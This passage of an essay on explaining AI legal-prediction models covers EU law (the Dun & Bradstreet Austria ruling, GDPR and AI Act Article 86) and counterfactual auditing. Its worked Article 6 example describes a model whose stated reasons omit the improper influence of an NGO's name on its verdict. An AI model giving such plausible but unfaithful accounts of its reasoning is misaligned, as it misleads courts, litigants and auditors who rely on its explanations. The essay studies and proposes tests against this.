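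The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. This explanation was short and easy to follow, but the score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the reason for the refusal.

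The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the one it had described, it would have to explain how it had reached the actual one. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual test shows.

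The ruling requires faithfulness in the sense that the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely convincing. However, it sets no threshold for faithfulness and no method for measuring it, and it does not say how CK could check what the agency tells her. An expert for the Austrian court had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and, for comparison, a year's worth of other scores calculated by the same rule. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

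Suppose that a public body in an EU country lets the Article 6 model by itself decide claims about delay. A heat map with a score for each of several hundred tokens would probably be too hard to read to satisfy the ruling. The model's stated reasoning is easy to read, but if it omits the NGO's influence, it may not describe the procedure actually applied. A sentence saying how the result would have differed without the NGO would be readable and informative, provided someone had tested this.

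### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR right leaves out much legal work, because a judge or lawyer usually makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act covers some of this work. Its list of high-risk systems, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, includes those that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. The Act justifies this in *Recital 61* (DATUREX) by the risk of "biases, errors and opacity". According to the European Commission, the entry does not cover some court tools, such as a chatbot that tells visitors about deadlines or a system that drafts press summaries of judgments. A law firm's own forecasting tool also seems to fall outside it, since the firm is neither a judicial authority nor acting for one.

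Article 86, whose text appears in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people the right to ask the deployer, the organisation using a high-risk system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision was based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the decision. Article 13 requires the developer to give the deployer enough information to interpret the system's output.

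In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The postponement covers systems used in the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Provision | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, and a right to contest many of them | Applies |
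| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of how a fully automated decision came about | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information from the developer to help the deployer interpret the output | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for court systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but probably has little practical effect yet |

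Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify court systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use before that date, unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Read literally, these rules mean that a court that adopts a tool in early 2027 and never changes its design might not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 until 2030.

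Even then, Article 86 may demand less than the GDPR ruling. A court could say that it had consulted a prediction and then give its own reasons for the decision, without explaining what had influenced the prediction. If the judge had largely followed the model, the losing party would still not learn about the NGO. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical impact beside the equivalent GDPR right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts accept that reading, an explanation that hides a decisive influence would be inadequate.

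### Must a model's reasons be the causes of its verdict?

Many lawyers would object that judges do not report the causes of their decisions either. Legal theorists distinguish discovery (how a judge arrives at an outcome) from justification (the argument that the outcome is right in law). A judge might begin with a hunch, find precedents that support it, and write an opinion that never mentions the hunch. An appeal court normally reviews the opinion, not the judge's psychology. On this view, a legal opinion is like a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how anyone found it. If a model's reasons are legally sound, its internal process should not matter, and asking for more would hold models to a standard that no judge meets.

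Legal soundness is a demanding standard. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that every important legal claim a model makes needs an authority that exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is current, and has the legal status that the model gives it. In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could answer yes and cite a real rule that gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A lawyer can find this mistake without knowing how the model works. An attribution map probably wouldn't reveal it, because it doesn't score rules that are missing from the input.

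The objection holds for some uses of a model. If a judge reads a model's draft as they would a barrister's argument, and then decides the case independently, only the quality of the argument matters, not what led the model to it.

Checking the law is not enough, however, when someone relies on the model's verdict, because sound legal arguments are often available for both sides. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that a good-faith argument can have proper legal support and still lose. In the Article 6 case, a model could write a respectable opinion for the applicant, based on the four-year wait and the date of the final judgment, or one for the state, emphasising the two adjournments the applicant had asked for. If the NGO's name determines which opinion the model writes, someone who checked only the law would accept either opinion and miss the name's effect.

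Writing reasons can also constrain a judge, who may change their mind if they cannot write a defensible opinion for the outcome they first favoured. There is less reason to assume this of a model, because the models Sadhu and colleagues tested often kept their verdicts when the legal authority changed. If the reasons don't constrain the verdict, correcting the reasons won't correct the verdict. Suppose the state proves that the model's two stated reasons, F2 and F4, are factually wrong, and the court removes them from the file. On the figures used throughout, the probability of "violation" falls from 0.90 to 0.65, so the model still predicts a violation. If the court also removes the NGO and the region (F5 and F6), the probability falls to 0.425 and the prediction changes to "no violation". To get that result, the state would have had to challenge two facts that the opinion never mentioned.

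Judges can hide improper motives too, and the law limits the damage by requiring them to step aside from cases in which they have an interest, assigning important cases to panels, and usually letting the losing side appeal. Some of these safeguards have no obvious equivalent for a model. But nobody can make a judge decide the same case again without knowing who represented the applicant, whereas an auditor can rerun a model with that information removed, often with little effort. It is therefore reasonable to ask for evidence about a model's verdict that nobody could get about a judge's.

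How much an improper influence matters also depends on what the prediction is for. A lawyer forecasting a case may want the model to take the NGO into account, if the NGO's cases really do succeed more often. But the lawyer still needs to know about this influence, because the predicted probability for a client with the same facts and no NGO is 0.775 instead of 0.90, which could affect whether to accept a settlement. A court deciding the claim, however, should give the NGO's name no weight.

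### What lawyers' ratings can and cannot show

One way to judge whether a model's explanations are good enough is to ask experienced lawyers to assess them. *Vichara*, the study of Indian appeals, asked three advocates, each with seven or eight years' experience, to rate 100 explanations, 25 from each of four models. They used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate clarity (how readable and coherent an explanation was), linking (how well it connected the facts to the predicted outcome) and usefulness (how much it would help a practitioner).

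The table sets their average ratings beside each model's F-score for predicting appeals on the larger of the study's two datasets.

| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | Prediction F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 72.1 |

The advocates agreed fairly well, with a kappa between 0.63 and 0.70, so their ratings are decent evidence of how the explanations read to Indian lawyers. But Mistral-7B, which came second on all three scales, was the worst of the four models at predicting outcomes on both datasets. With only four models this could be chance, but it fits the earlier finding by Raina and colleagues that the quality of a legal assessment was almost unrelated to whether the decision was correct.

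All three scales measure plausibility. The advocates saw the case document, the predicted outcome and the explanation, but nothing about how the model would behave if the facts changed. Under the study's guidelines, an explanation earns top marks for linking if it is a coherent justification that clearly supports the prediction, and for usefulness if it "effectively mirrors real-world legal reasoning". An explanation could earn full marks on all three scales even if it concealed the influence of a party's name on the prediction.

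This worry applies in practice to *Vichara*, which predicts the outcome by comparing what the appellant wanted with the court's own determinations, extracted from the document. These include the last sentence that it classifies as part of the court's ruling. The model then writes the explanation, with the predicted outcome as one of its inputs. The explanation is therefore post-hoc, and it may read well partly because it draws on reasons the court gave.

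Low ratings are no more reliable, because the unreadable fragments in the study by Namazov and colleagues may still have come from passages that influenced the model.

A better test of usefulness is whether explanations improve people's decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study of hiring systems, cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of people screening CVs. If judges respond the same way, having a human make the final decision will not reliably remove a model's bias. A convincing but false explanation could make this worse, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

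An experiment with lawyers could measure this directly. Researchers would plant an improper influence in some cases, so they would know when the model's prediction depended on it. One group of lawyers would see only the prediction, a second would also see the stated reasoning, and a third would see both, along with a list of influential facts and the results of counterfactual tests. The researchers would mainly measure how often each group rejected the predictions that depended on the planted influence. They would also have to count how often each group rejected good predictions, because an explanation that simply made lawyers distrust the model would do well on the first measure.

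### A report that a legal user could act on

A useful report on a single prediction would begin with the facts and law that the model cites. It should give a paragraph number for each factual claim, so that the reader can find it, and an authority for each legal claim, with a note on whether the authority supports the claim in this case. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a suitable set of labels, including direct support, partial support, contradiction and "no address", for a source that is on the right topic but doesn't deal with the point. They let a language model suggest the labels but want an expert to confirm those that carry a high risk for the user, because automatic evaluators make some of the same mistakes as the models they assess.

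The explanation would next list the influential facts that the model did not cite, with their attribution scores. In the Article 6 case, these are the NGO and the region. It would also list the applicant's adjournments, because they are the state's best argument and a reader should know that they barely affected the prediction. The starting date, F1, could go in an appendix. Someone with legal training has to make these choices, because an attribution score does not show whether a fact is legally proper.

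The third part would give the results of counterfactual tests on both groups of facts:

| Change to the case | Probability of "violation" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Violation |
| Remove the cited facts (F2 and F4) | 0.65 | Violation |
| Remove the NGO and the region (F5 and F6) | 0.675 | Violation |
| Remove all four | 0.425 | No violation |

A lawyer for the state could use the second row to argue that the prediction does not depend on the reasons given for it. The applicant's lawyer could reply with the third row, which shows that the model would have predicted a violation without the NGO or the region. Both lawyers would be right. The improper facts made the model much more confident but did not decide this case. A judge might therefore treat their influence much as an appeal court treats an error that did not change the result. In the borderline case described earlier,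 adding the NGO changed the prediction, so the same argument would not be available.

As in the earlier tests, the model has to write new reasoning for each version of the case, and it is better to replace a fact than delete it, for example by changing the NGO to an unknown lawyer. The report should give the number of runs and the margin of error. It should also name the exact version of the model and the prompt, because a change to either could alter the results.

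Roy and colleagues recommend that hiring systems record the evidence, the model's assessments, any authorised exceptions and the final decision separately. Courts would benefit from the same separation. Suppose a judge tells the Article 6 model to disregard the adjournments because the national court had caused them. The prediction might look the same as if the model had included the adjournments and given them little weight. A party who wanted to appeal would need to know whether the judge or the model had discounted them. Roy and colleagues point out that a consistent record does not show that an explanation matches the model's internal reasoning, so courts would still need the counterfactual tests.

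Most people affected by a decision could not produce such a report because they have no access to the system, so the organisation that uses the model would have to run the tests or commission them. Trade secrets are a weak excuse for refusing, since the results show how the model responds to changes in one case without revealing its code or parameters.
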